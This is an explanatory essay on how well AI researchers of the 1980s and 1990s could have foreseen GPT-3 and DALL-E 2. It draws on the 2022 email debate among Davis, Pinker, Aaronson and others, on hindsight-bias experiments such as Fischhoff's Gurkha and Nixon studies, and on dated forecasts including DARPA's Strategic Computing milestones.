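# How well did AI researchers of the 1980s and 1990s foresee modern language and vision systems?

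## The dispute over GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, and the four questions in it

GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 are artificial intelligence (AI) programs from the American company OpenAI. GPT-3, released in 2020, writes text, and DALL-E 2, released in 2022, makes pictures from captions. In June 2022 an argument arose over whether AI researchers of 1980 or 1990, if told what these programs could do, would have concluded that machines had nearly caught up with people.

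Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disputes a claim he had heard from unnamed friends about how people in 1980 or 1990 would have reacted to recent AI programs. Davis (2022), in *What has surprised me in computer technology*, a note of 14 June, reports the claim that anyone in those years who heard about DALL-E 2, GPT-3 and LaMDA (a conversational program from Google) would have been flabbergasted, and would have inferred that by 2022 AI programs must be close to human-level intelligence, sentience and so on. "Human-level" here means matching people across the full range of intellectual tasks. Davis, who remembers both years, grants that his earlier self would have been impressed, but he rejects the inference. He argues that a fair presentation would have included the "weird failure modes" along with the successes, and that anyone who saw both would have thought there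 was clearly a long way to go.

Davis also distinguishes how engineers built the programs from what the programs do. The engineers started with almost no built-in knowledge and fitted the programs to vast quantities of data, a method called corpus-based learning. He says this method would certainly have surprised him, but he thinks what the programs do would have been much less surprising.

All this rests on Davis's memory of what he thought thirty and forty years earlier. Some people suggested that he was jaded, contrary and subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how well one foresaw an outcome after learning it. Davis concedes that there may be some truth in this, but lists developments in computing that did surprise him. The list makes his account more credible, though it is still the recollection of one person.

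### The emails of June 2022

The argument about 1980 came up during a broader one about scaling, that is, whether the same kind of program, made larger and larger, would eventually be able to do all the intellectual work that people do. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, describes a round of emails that month among six people: Davis; the psychologist Steven Pinker; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and Davis's frequent co-author; Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist known for his books on minds and machines; the blogger Scott Alexander; and Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing who was about to spend a year at OpenAI.

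According to Aaronson, Pinker, Davis, Marcus and Hofstadter were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Hofstadter only partly fits the first group, because he also said he was terrified of how powerful such systems would become.

In an essay that Aaronson published, Pinker calls GPT-3 "fundamentally a text extrapolator". He argues that people use language to express and perceive intentions, and that GPT-3 has no way to do either. He adds that it needed half a trillion words of training text, equivalent to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas a child gets pretty good at language after three years. But he admits that these systems refuted his intuitions about what a very large trained network could do.

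Aaronson replied that both camps accept the same facts and disagree about which to put last. One camp says that GPT-3 is mind-bogglingly impressive and refuted confident predictions of failure, but is in the end a text-prediction engine that will go along with any absurd premise. The other camp makes the same points in the reverse order. This describes the quarrel well, but nobody in the exchange supports the claim about refuted predictions, and Aaronson does not say who made them or when. Aaronson and Alexander are too young to remember what researchers expected in 1980, Pinker was a psychologist, and the published essays do not discuss the subject.

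### What the two systems did

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that computes a probability for each possible next fragment of a text. To generate text, it picks a fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to what the user typed, and repeats. It can turn a headline into an article or answer a question this way. The program uses a neural network, a large mesh of simple arithmetic units, with 175 billion adjustable numbers called parameters. Training set those numbers, and nobody wrote in rules of grammar or facts about the world.

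GPT-3 did well at short news stories. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers took 25 articles from the website newser.com, gave the titles and subtitles to models of several sizes, and asked people to tell the resulting stories of about 200 words from the real ones. For the largest model, people were right 52% of the time, according to *Exploring Transformers in Natural Language Generation* (2021), barely better than chance. This result calls for a little caution, because *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) reports that untrained judges also failed to tell machine text from human text across three kinds of writing, and that they relied on surface qualities. So GPT-3's prose looked human to a casual reader, which is a real achievement but a narrower one than writing good journalism.

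Hofstadter's essay for *The Economist*, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, gives typical examples of GPT-3's failures. He and his colleague David Bender asked it when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt, and it answered October 2016. When they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit. Hofstadter called the program "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it has no idea that it has no idea.

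How typical the failure was depends partly on the set-up. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, shows GPT-3 answering nonsense questions with "Yo be real", including one about the first undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa. GPT-3 also gives that answer to a sensible question about the size of a historical figure's childhood home. So it could often flag absurd questions when the set-up gave it a way to do so, but not reliably. Anyone preparing Davis's "fair presentation" would have to decide which of these transcripts to show.

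DALL-E 2 takes in a caption and puts out an image. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, explain the two stages. They use an existing model, CLIP, that turns any picture into a list of numbers capturing its content and style. Call the caption $y$, the picture $x$ and the list of numbers $z$. Then

$$P(x \mid y) = P(x \mid z, y)\,P(z \mid y)$$

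The system first samples a plausible $z$ for the caption (the factor on the right), then generates a picture to fit that $z$ (the factor on the left). The second stage starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Two more networks then enlarge the picture to 1024 by 1024. OpenAI trained the picture-to-numbers model on about 650 million images and the rest on about 250 million.

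Given the caption "a teddy bear on a skateboard in times square", DALL-E 2 produced a photorealistic image of exactly that. Given "a red cube on top of a blue cube", it mixed up the cubes' colours. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the list of numbers records that red, blue and cubes are present without tying each colour to its cube. The system also garbled lettering. Davis and Aaronson, who took opposite sides in the emails, had tested it together with Marcus that spring, using 14 deliberately hard captions and generating ten images for each. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) reports that 5 of the captions produced at least one fully correct image, and that none produced ten.

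Most people could not check any of this at the time, because OpenAI did not release DALL-E 2 as a beta until July 2022 (*A Friendly Face*, 2023), some weeks after Davis wrote.

Newer systems have long since overtaken both programs, so the failures described here, which date from 2020 and 2022, should not be read as limits of AI in general. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, the company shut down the original GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024 and DALL-E 2 on 12 May 2026. It has since set a shutdown date in February 2027 for gpt-image-2, one of the models it had recommended in place of DALL-E 2. Researchers who want to know how a reader of 1980 would have reacted to GPT-3 can no longer try new questions on it through OpenAI's ordinary service, and have to work largely from outputs that people recorded while it ran.

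### AI around 1980 and 1990

In 1980 most AI researchers built programs by writing knowledge into them. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society, contrasts that era with the present in a table. In the older approach, people formulated rules, coded knowledge explicitly and had the program search through possibilities. In the newer one, the system trains itself on a mass of data, and its knowledge is spread across the connections of a network. The commercial product of the older approach was the expert system. An engineer interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor, and wrote down the specialist's knowledge as hundreds of if-then rules, which the program chained together to reach a conclusion. These programs could do well within their specialty but had no knowledge to draw on outside it. Cyc, begun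 in 1984, was an ambitious attempt to fix this by writing down common sense piece by piece. The columnist concludes that Cyc mostly highlighted the limits of the whole approach. A computer science student in the early 1990s, the columnist recalls doing simplified exercises in AI classes and learning only later that the techniques would have failed on real problems.

Neural networks had been out of favour for about a decade by 1980. They came back in 1986, when backpropagation, a practical method for training networks of several layers, became widely known. By 1990 a network at Bell Labs could read handwritten digits from envelopes, and other successes were on about the same scale. Most networks solved toy problems but failed on larger ones, and many researchers lost interest again during the 1990s.

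Speech recognition is where the ancestors of GPT-3 were. From the 1970s a group at IBM treated the task as a problem in probability. Given a recorded sound $A$, find the word sequence $W$ that maximises

$$P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

The first factor measures how well the words would account for the sound. Researchers usually computed it with a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the output of a sequence of states that can't be observed directly. The second factor, which measures how likely the words are as English, is a language model in the same sense that GPT-3 is. IBM's version estimated each word's probability from the two words before it, using counts from a body of text. The *Communications* column also traces today's text generators back to the hidden Markov models of the 1980s, since both rely on huge sets of training data to choose a plausible next word. So when Davis says that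 the *construction* of GPT-3 would have surprised him, the surprise must have been that next-word prediction, scaled up, would yield essays and answers without anyone adding hand-written knowledge. The idea of predicting the next word can hardly have surprised him, because speech engineers were already using it.

The machines and the data of the time made that hard to imagine. A university department in 1980 might share a VAX-11/780, a computer with a few megabytes of memory. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, on the order of a hundred thousand times as much. The Brown Corpus, the standard collection of English text for computer study, held about a million words, while Pinker gives a figure of half a trillion for GPT-3. There was nowhere to get hundreds of millions of captioned pictures before the World Wide Web, and Davis himself remarks that all the recent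 successes in language and vision depend on the web.

The two years in the friends' claim are therefore different starting points. Davis dates the rise of corpus-based learning from about 1990 and calls it decisive by 2000. A researcher in 1990 could have seen backpropagation working and statistical methods overtaking others in speech recognition, but in 1980 would have had much less reason to take either seriously.

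### Four questions

The dispute mixes four questions: what researchers forecast, what they said a machine must do to count as intelligent, what they would have concluded from seeing GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, and what they actually said afterwards. Answering one doesn't settle the others. Somebody in 1980 could have expected fluent machine prose no earlier than 2100, believed that such prose would prove intelligence, and still changed their mind after reading GPT-3's answer about the Golden Gate Bridge being transported across Egypt.

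Finding out what researchers forecast, and for when, requires dated forecasts, which are predictions whose wording and date survive in a document from the time. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, predicted that the "singularity", when machines that have reached human parity begin to design their own successors, would arrive between 2005 and 2030, according to Communications of the ACM. Davis recalls telling his wife around 1984 that they would not live to see anything like YouTube or Netflix. His recollection is specific and makes him look wrong, which are both reasons to believe it, but it comes from 2022, so it is a retrospective report, something a person says later about what they used to expect. One weakness of dated forecasts is that they come from people who enjoy forecasting. They also don't necessarily show what a researcher believed about intelligence, since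 someone who got the date of an ability badly wrong may never have thought that the ability showed intelligence.

Published tests, definitions and challenge problems show what a machine had to do to count as intelligent. They have to be older than the systems being judged, because people stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. This is known as the AI effect, and Larry Tesler, a computer scientist at Xerox PARC, described it as "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The textbooks of the period don't help much. According to the *Communications* column, textbook writers dropped the aim of human-like intelligence after the early predictions had proved embarrassing. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook spoke of making computers more useful and understanding the principles of intelligence, and Elaine Rich recommended her 1983 definition of AI because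 it avoided philosophical disputes about the word. Explicit criteria therefore have to come from the people who kept arguing about what counts as intelligence.

Davis and his friends were actually disputing what these researchers would have concluded if someone had shown them the systems. No document can answer that counterfactual question directly. One can reason towards an answer from the criteria researchers published and from how they reacted to the impressive programs of their own day, but the result will depend heavily on the demonstration. The friends imagined people who were told about amazing things, while Davis imagined people who saw the failures too, and both could be right about the audience they imagined. The *Communications* column gives an example from ChatGPT, a successor of GPT-3. Given the standard wording of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about game-show doors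 and probability, ChatGPT explained the solution concisely and correctly. The author writes that the builders of Cyc dreamed in the 1980s of a system that could understand and answer that question. An observer from 1985 who saw only this answer would have had good reason to be stunned. The author then changed a word or two in six different ways, so that switching doors no longer helped, and each time ChatGPT still advised switching.

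The remaining evidence is what researchers said afterwards, in many retrospective reports and recorded reactions that conflict with one another. Davis says the accomplishments as such would not have surprised him so much. Hofstadter, who was also at work in 1980, says of a list of achievements that begins with GPT-3 that he never expected to see any of them in his lifetime. Yet he saw no understanding in GPT-3 at the time, so he was astonished but did not draw the friends' conclusion. The LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* discusses his later change of mind, which was partly about how the networks are built. He says he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction. Aaronson writes in *On being wrong about AI* that even with hindsight he knows of no principle by which he should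 have predicted what happened, but he was a child in the 1980s, so his report is not evidence about that decade's researchers. Such statements are good evidence of what people came to think once the systems existed, but much weaker evidence of what they expected in 1980. Where one of them contradicts a document from the time, the document should take precedence.

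## Why later memories are weak evidence

Psychologists have spent about fifty years measuring how badly people remember what they used to expect. Their results apply equally to Davis's account of his younger self and to his friends' belief that people in 1980 would have been flabbergasted, since everyone in the dispute already knew what GPT-3 could do. The experiments also show roughly how large the error is, and it is smaller than the phrase "20/20 hindsight" suggests.

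### The Gurkha war and Nixon's travels

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) describes an experiment with students in Israel. They read a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some details favoured the Gurkhas, who were brave and fought on ground that suited their raids. Others could favour the British, whose officers learned caution after severe setbacks. The students assigned probabilities totalling 100% to four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of those four groups read something false.

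English-speaking students who read only the passage gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The probability given to a Gurkha victory also rose, from 21.3% to 38.4%, among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using further passages on a near-riot in Atlanta and on two psychotherapy patients, which gave him 24 comparisons. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In terms of odds, the rise was steepest for outcomes that had looked unlikely beforehand, which makes it harder to trust people's memories of whether GPT-3 would have seemed far-fetched.

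Giving a higher number after learning the outcome may be reasonable, because if the Gurkhas won, the mountains may have mattered more than one would have guessed. Fischhoff accepts this possibility, so in a second experiment he told readers an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their figures for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, he asked readers to guess how other students, who didn't know the outcome, had answered. Readers who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than readers who made the same guess without knowing it. Davis's claim about his younger self resembles the second task, and his friends' claim about anyone alive in 1980 resembles the third.

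Knowing the ending also changed which facts looked important. Fischhoff asked readers to rate the relevance of each detail on a seven-point scale. In one class, students who read only the passage gave the detail about officers learning caution an average of 4.28, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 5.78 and those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. The same can happen with the history of AI. IBM's work on next-word prediction looks like the obvious clue to someone who has used GPT-3, but few people in 1985 had reason to single it out.

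None of these readers had an earlier opinion of the Gurkha war to remember. Fischhoff and Beyth tested real memories in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974 technical report; 1975 journal paper). In 1972, students at two Israeli universities gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each of President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow, such as that he would meet Mao at least once, or that the United States and the Soviet Union would agree to a joint space programme. Nobody told the students that their memory would be tested. Weeks or months later, the researchers asked them to recall their probabilities or, if they had forgotten, to provide the ones they would have given at the time. Each student then marked which events they believed had happened.

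About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. Davis was looking back over three or four decades, far longer than any interval Fischhoff and Beyth tested.

They also fitted straight lines to the typical recollections. Let $p$ be the percentage a student originally gave. For events the student believed had happened,

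$$\text{recalled} \approx 54 + 0.37\,p$$

and for events the student believed had not happened,

$$\text{recalled} \approx 7 + 0.63\,p$$

Students who had originally given an event a 20% chance later remembered giving it about 61% if they thought it had happened, and about 20% if not. These figures are rough because some of the data points behind them are based on five or fewer judgements, but the effect was large. The students believed that about 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened. Yet they remembered giving almost none of the events that happened a chance below 30%, so they recalled a year with fewer surprises than they had experienced.

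The bias was weaker for events that failed to happen, where only 57% of students mostly remembered lower figures than they had given. Part of Davis's note concerns hopes that were largely unfulfilled. He recalls that forty and fifty years earlier he and his colleagues expected the computational study of learning to solve the philosophical problem of induction, and expected AI to progress together with cognitive psychology. Given the Nixon evidence, these memories deserve somewhat more trust than a memory of having half expected something that came true.

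### Misremembering, inevitability and foreseeability

*Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), calls the Gurkha set-up the hypothetical design and the Nixon set-up the memory design. In the hypothetical design, researchers compare two groups, one of which has to pretend not to know the outcome. In the memory design, they compare a person's recollection with their earlier answer. Only the memory design can show directly that somebody has misremembered.

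Roese and Vohs also separate three beliefs that people tend to group together as hindsight. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is a belief about the world ("It had to happen"), and foreseeability is a belief about one's own ability to predict ("I knew it would happen"). A researcher might correctly remember having forecast 2050 and still feel that something like GPT-3 was bound to arrive once the web had filled up with text. Another might think it wasn't inevitable but still be sure of having had a hunch that it would happen. Roese and Vohs cite experiments in which these beliefs varied partly independently of each other, though they call the evidence sparse.

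Davis's claim that the accomplishments as such would not have surprised him so much is mostly about foreseeability, which makes it hard to check. A document from 1985 can show that someone misremembers a date, but it can't easily refute their belief about what would have surprised them at the time.

People can misremember a guess even when nobody has told them the answer. In *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) set out to repeat a 2023 experiment in which people estimated the values of some objects, then learned the values of other objects in the same domain. Participants recalled their first estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. They also got better at estimating new objects, so the distortion accompanied real learning. Someone who has followed AI for thirty years has learned a lot about the field, and could misremember a guess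 from 1990 even if the question is still open.

### Measuring the shift

For a forecast with a date in it, the size of the distortion is the share of the distance between the original forecast and the outcome that the recollection has covered:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{recalled} - \text{original}}{\text{outcome} - \text{original}}$$

Take an invented case. In 1990 a researcher writes that computers will hold a fluent conversation by 2050. They do so in 2025, and afterwards the researcher remembers having said 2035. The shift is

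$$\frac{2035 - 2050}{2025 - 2050} = \frac{-15}{-25} = 0.6$$

or 60%. A perfect memory gives 0, and a researcher who claims to have named the right year gives 100%. A negative figure means that the recollection has moved away from the outcome, so that the person claims to have been more wrong than they were. The measure breaks down when the original forecast was nearly right, because a slip of one year can then count as 50% or 100%. It works for probabilities too, if one treats an event that happened as 100%. The Nixon event that went from 20% to about 61% shifted by roughly half.

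Hindsight bias looks smaller when averaged over many experiments. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and giving it a higher probability, which they call small. They estimate that the bias might change nobody's decisions, and would change those of at most 7 to 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found a difference between groups of 0.39 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. The two results nearly agree, since a correlation of 0.17 converts to a difference of about 0.35. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a difference of 0.39 means that about 65% of people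 who know an outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't. With no bias, the figure would be 50%.

Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories. A researcher's past expectations of AI are closer to the events and case histories. A later meta-analysis, *Age differences in hindsight bias*, distinguishes failing to retrieve the old judgement from rebuilding it with a bias towards the known answer. After thirty years, most of what a researcher remembers expecting is probably rebuilt.

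Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists three attempts at Fischhoff's study. Chen and colleagues, in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated the version in which people answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations with 890 participants. FORRT records the other two attempts as failures, one by Pinto in 2024 and one by Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo in *Hindsight Bias* (2025). That is a poor record for a textbook effect, but the two general meta-analyses that support it each cover roughly a hundred studies. However, 83 of the 95 studies that Guilbault and colleagues used had been published, and journals prefer positive results. The effect is very likely real, and the true average may be somewhat below 0.39.

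AI researchers might be better than students at remembering their own forecasts, but Roese and Vohs find the evidence on expertise divided. The 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to less bias, while the 2004 one, which defined experts more narrowly, found no link. Roese and Vohs suggest that expertise helps people who get clear and frequent feedback, such as chess players and weather forecasters, and helps much less where feedback is sparse, as it is for political experts. AI forecasting looks much closer to the political case, because a researcher who guessed in 1985 what computers would do in 2020 got one answer after 35 years.

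### Davis's two dates for one forecast

Davis told his wife that they would never see anything like YouTube, and his changing date for this forecast is a small example of an unstable memory. In his note of June 2022 he dates it to "around 1984 or so". In a December 2023 comment under Aaronson's post on being wrong about AI, he dates it to "1988 or so".

This proves very little. Davis marks both dates as approximate, and four years is a modest slip for a remark made at home in the 1980s. No document shows which date is right, if either is, so nobody can calculate how far his memory shifted. Both times he admits he was wrong and gives the same reason, that he underestimated how much bandwidth engineers would achieve. Hindsight bias about the forecast's content should have made him remember half expecting online video, but the forecast he remembers became, if anything, more pessimistic. In 2022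 he remembers saying that the two of them wouldn't live to see online video, and in 2023 that people would never have it.

The date would matter more for a recollection about AI itself. Neural networks came back into favour in 1986, so a scornful remark about them from 1984 would mean something different from one made in 1988. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment that casts doubt on such dates. People repeatedly estimated how a sequence of events would end as they watched it, then tried to reproduce those estimates afterwards. They correctly recalled how their confidence had risen, but placed each rise too early. The sequence lasted under a minute, so the result is weak evidence about memories spanning decades. Still, a researcher who says "I took neural networks seriously by 1990" may remember the change of mind correctly but get the year wrong.

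### Overstating one's past disbelief

In the 2023 comment, Davis tells the YouTube story alongside two others about his family. His father saw no point in FORTRAN, an early programming language, because people could write in machine language. His father's grandfather put most of his money into a brewery a week before the passage of the Volstead Act, the law that enforced Prohibition. Davis would not have included a forecast that was only a few years out. He also says, in both tellings, that his wife likes to remind him of the YouTube prediction, which helps explain why he still remembers it and not hundreds of duller guesses. Anyone who collects researchers' recollections will get too many spectacular misses, and retelling may have exaggerated some of them.

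The Nixon data show a slight sign of this error. One class made predictions in February and recalled them in June. For events that hadn't happened, about 60% of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had, the opposite of the expected pattern. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that the trips were notable for how little came of them, so students remembered being surprised and then exaggerated what they had expected. The effect was small enough to be chance, and the explanation came after the result, so this is only a hint.

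Other research on surprise is mixed. According to Roese and Vohs, a surprising outcome can strengthen hindsight bias, but only if people find an explanation for it. People who felt in control of something that went badly tend to say "I never could have seen it coming", which excuses them from blame, while bystanders at an election or a football match tend to say they knew all along. AI researchers have been in both positions. Someone who spent the 1980s writing rules by hand has a motive to say that nobody could have foreseen the success of training on data. A critic who took no part in building large models has a motive to say that nothing about them was surprising. These motives are guesses about types of people, and they don't show that any particular researcher is misreporting.

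Readers therefore can't correct a recollection by assuming that all recollections are wrong in the same way and adjusting for it. Researchers who say "I expected something like this" probably overstate their foresight on average, but those who say "I'd have sworn it was impossible" may also overstate their doubt.

### When the standard changes and the memory doesn't

A person can remember the past accurately and still be unreliable on the question Davis and his friends were arguing about. Suppose a researcher believed in 1990 that any machine able to converse fluently must be intelligent. In 2022 she remembers this belief perfectly, but she has seen a machine converse fluently and says that this no longer proves a machine intelligent. She has changed her standard, and if she did so because a machine met it, this is an example of the AI effect.

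*Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a late 2025 article in Scientific American, opens with a claim similar to the one Davis was disputing. A friend of the author's says that most people in 1995 would have considered today's systems humanlike in intelligence, and that the goalposts move each time AI improves. The article's main example is chess, which symbolized thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and then mattered much less to the discussion. It also reports Hofstadter's explanation that people move the goalposts to keep humanity distinct. This makes the AI effect plausible, but it doesn't establish what people in 1995 would have said, because the friend is only imagining their reaction.

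In experiments published in 2023, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that people rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human after learning about advances in AI. This fits Hofstadter's explanation, since news of what machines could do changed the ratings. But the participants were judging what makes someone human, not whether a machine is intelligent. The experiments also leave open whether AI researchers who have published their criteria react in the same way.

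The AI effect isn't always a fault. A standard may rightly change when a test turns out to be easier than people thought. The reasoning is ordinary probability. How strongly a pass should count in favour of general intelligence depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{general intelligence})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no general intelligence})}$$

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that someone in 1980 thinks a generally intelligent machine would certainly play championship chess, and that a machine without general intelligence would have a 1% chance of doing so. Championship play would be 100 times as likely from the generally intelligent machine, so a win would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Then engineers build Deep Blue, which beats the world champion and can do nothing else. The 1% was far too low. If the right figure is 50%, championship play is only twice as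 likely from a generally intelligent machine, and the person *should* stop treating it as much of a sign of general intelligence.

An honest revision of an earlier view can look the same from outside as a self-serving one. In his note, for example, Davis admits that he was far too confident about the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks a program to work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences that seem to need common sense. He had been loudly assuring everyone he knew that no program would beat the challenge until language researchers turned to methods based on written-in knowledge. In May 2019 he jumped out of his seat when he learned that a system built on a language model had scored 75%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The score alone doesn't show whether language models understand more than he had thought or the challenge requires less understanding than he had thought.

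If a system passes a test but fails on close variants that any person who understood the original would handle, that is a good reason to think less of the test. ChatGPT's failures on altered versions of the Monty Hall puzzle are evidence of this kind. If the only argument against a test is that a machine has passed it, the change of standard deserves suspicion. It also matters whether the person now rejecting the test had expressed doubts about it earlier, which has to be checked against what they wrote at the time.

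### Written records and other remedies

A record made at the time is the best safeguard against misremembering. Aaronson's post discusses an example from December 2023, when critics on Twitter brought up a 2009 podcast in which he had said that superhuman AI might plausibly be thousands of years away. The recording showed what he had said, so no one had to rely on his memory, and he accepts that he was wrong.

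Having made a forecast helps people recall their earlier views accurately only if a record of it survives. Some of the students who filled in Fischhoff and Beyth's later questionnaires had never made any predictions, and instead reconstructed the ones they would have made. Their answers were biased in the same direction, and to about the same degree, as those of students who had made predictions beforehand. A researcher who remembers making a definite public prediction is therefore no better protected from this bias unless someone can find the text. Even a record does not remove the feeling that the outcome was inevitable. A person can read their own forecast that something would happen in 2050, accept that they wrote it, and still think it was always likely to happen in 2025.

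Another remedy is to consider the opposite, by explaining how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs call it consistently effective. In their main example, physicians learned the correct diagnosis of a case, and some first had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might be true. This reduced their hindsight bias but did not eliminate it. Two or three alternatives work best. People who have to produce ten find it hard, and take the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome was the only likely one.

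Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis, however, found that studies that tried to reduce the bias didn't show smaller effects than studies that didn't try. It averaged over many kinds of attempts, so it could have obscured one technique that works, but "consistently effective" still looks too strong. Even so, the technique takes only a few minutes to try. Someone who thinks GPT-3 was coming all along could imagine a world in which the web stayed small, or in which chips stopped improving in 1995, and ask whether an observer in 1990 could have ruled out either one.

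The most direct solution is to use judges who don't know the outcome. Fischhoff's whole measurement depends on such judges, the groups who were given only the passage. He also mentions five experiments in which, for people who didn't know how an event ended, it made no difference to their estimates whether the event lay in the past or the future. A judge who doesn't know the outcome is therefore a fair substitute for an observer at the time.

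Nobody can recruit judges who don't know the outcome for this question, because every working computer scientist has heard of language models. But people who score old forecasts can partly guard against hindsight. For example, one person reads a prediction from 1988 and writes down exactly what would make it true, before anyone looks up what happened. A second person then checks the facts against those criteria. The first person still knows roughly how AI has gone, so some bias will remain, but stretching a vague phrase to fit the known result becomes much harder. None of the experiments described above tested this method, so the case for it rests on argument.

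## Collecting dated forecasts from the 1980s and 1990s

Scoring a forecast requires knowing what the forecaster said. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years. People still cite this as a classic example of AI hype. Luke Muehlhauser checked the sources for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and found that Minsky had vehemently denied the remark when he saw it in print. Another researcher, who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky may still have said something like it, but the quotation shouldn't be included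 in a list of his forecasts.

Some genuine quotations are also useless as forecasts. In 1977 John McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that success would take five to 500 years. So far, only success before 1982 could have proved him wrong. His former student Hans Moravec recalled the line in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) as two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy may have told the joke in several ways, or Moravec may have misremembered it.

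A collector should copy out each forecast's exact words and date, then note the deadline, the ability predicted and any conditions. The notes should separate capability forecasts from adoption forecasts, because one working demonstration shows that something is technically possible, but common use may take decades longer. A forecast of "ten years, if Congress pays" hasn't failed if Congress didn't provide the money. The collector should also note what the forecaster stood to gain, since a programme manager asking for money has a reason to name early dates, though those dates may still be right.

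Muehlhauser reports that a search for published individual forecasts of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Most of the usable forecasts from the 1980s are about narrower abilities and come from people who were running a project or trying to get one funded.

### DARPA's milestones for 1986 to 1993

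The most precise forecasts of the 1980s are in a funding plan from DARPA, the research agency of the American defence department. *Strategic Computing*, dated 28 October 1983, proposed to spend about $600 million over five years on "machine intelligence technology". DARPA wanted to demonstrate three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help a naval commander manage a battle. These systems needed vision, speech and language, and DARPA set objectives for each of these three capabilities by fiscal year (ending 30 September).

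| Fiscal year | Vision | Speech | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Recognise simple terrain with crude objects | 100 words from one known speaker in severe noise | Commands and queries to a database or expert system |
| 1988 | Match landmarks to maps in simple terrain | Sentences from 1,000 words, adapting to the speaker, in low noise | Understand paragraph-length reports on one subject |
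| 1989 | | Connected speech from 200 words, any speaker, in severe noise and high stress | |
| 1990 | Landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | | Planning assistant that converses about a task |
| 1992 | Reconnaissance in a changing environment | Sentences from 10,000 words, any speaker, natural grammar, in moderate noise | |
| 1993 | | | System for several users that analyses and explains streams of text |

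All of these statements describe capabilities far short of human-level intelligence. DARPA expected the vehicle's vision and movement to be at least analogous to those of lower animals. It also allowed for changes to its plans, calling its planning "a dynamic process" and leaving the yearly budgets after 1986 open.

The plan was also meant to sell the programme. DARPA presented it to Congress that October, according to Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*. Robert Kahn, who headed the agency's computing office, wanted to put new technology into the world and see what uses emerged, but such a programme seemed impossible to sell in Washington. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, helped build the pitch around the three military systems. The need to sell the plan is a reason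 to expect optimistic dates, particularly for the vehicle.

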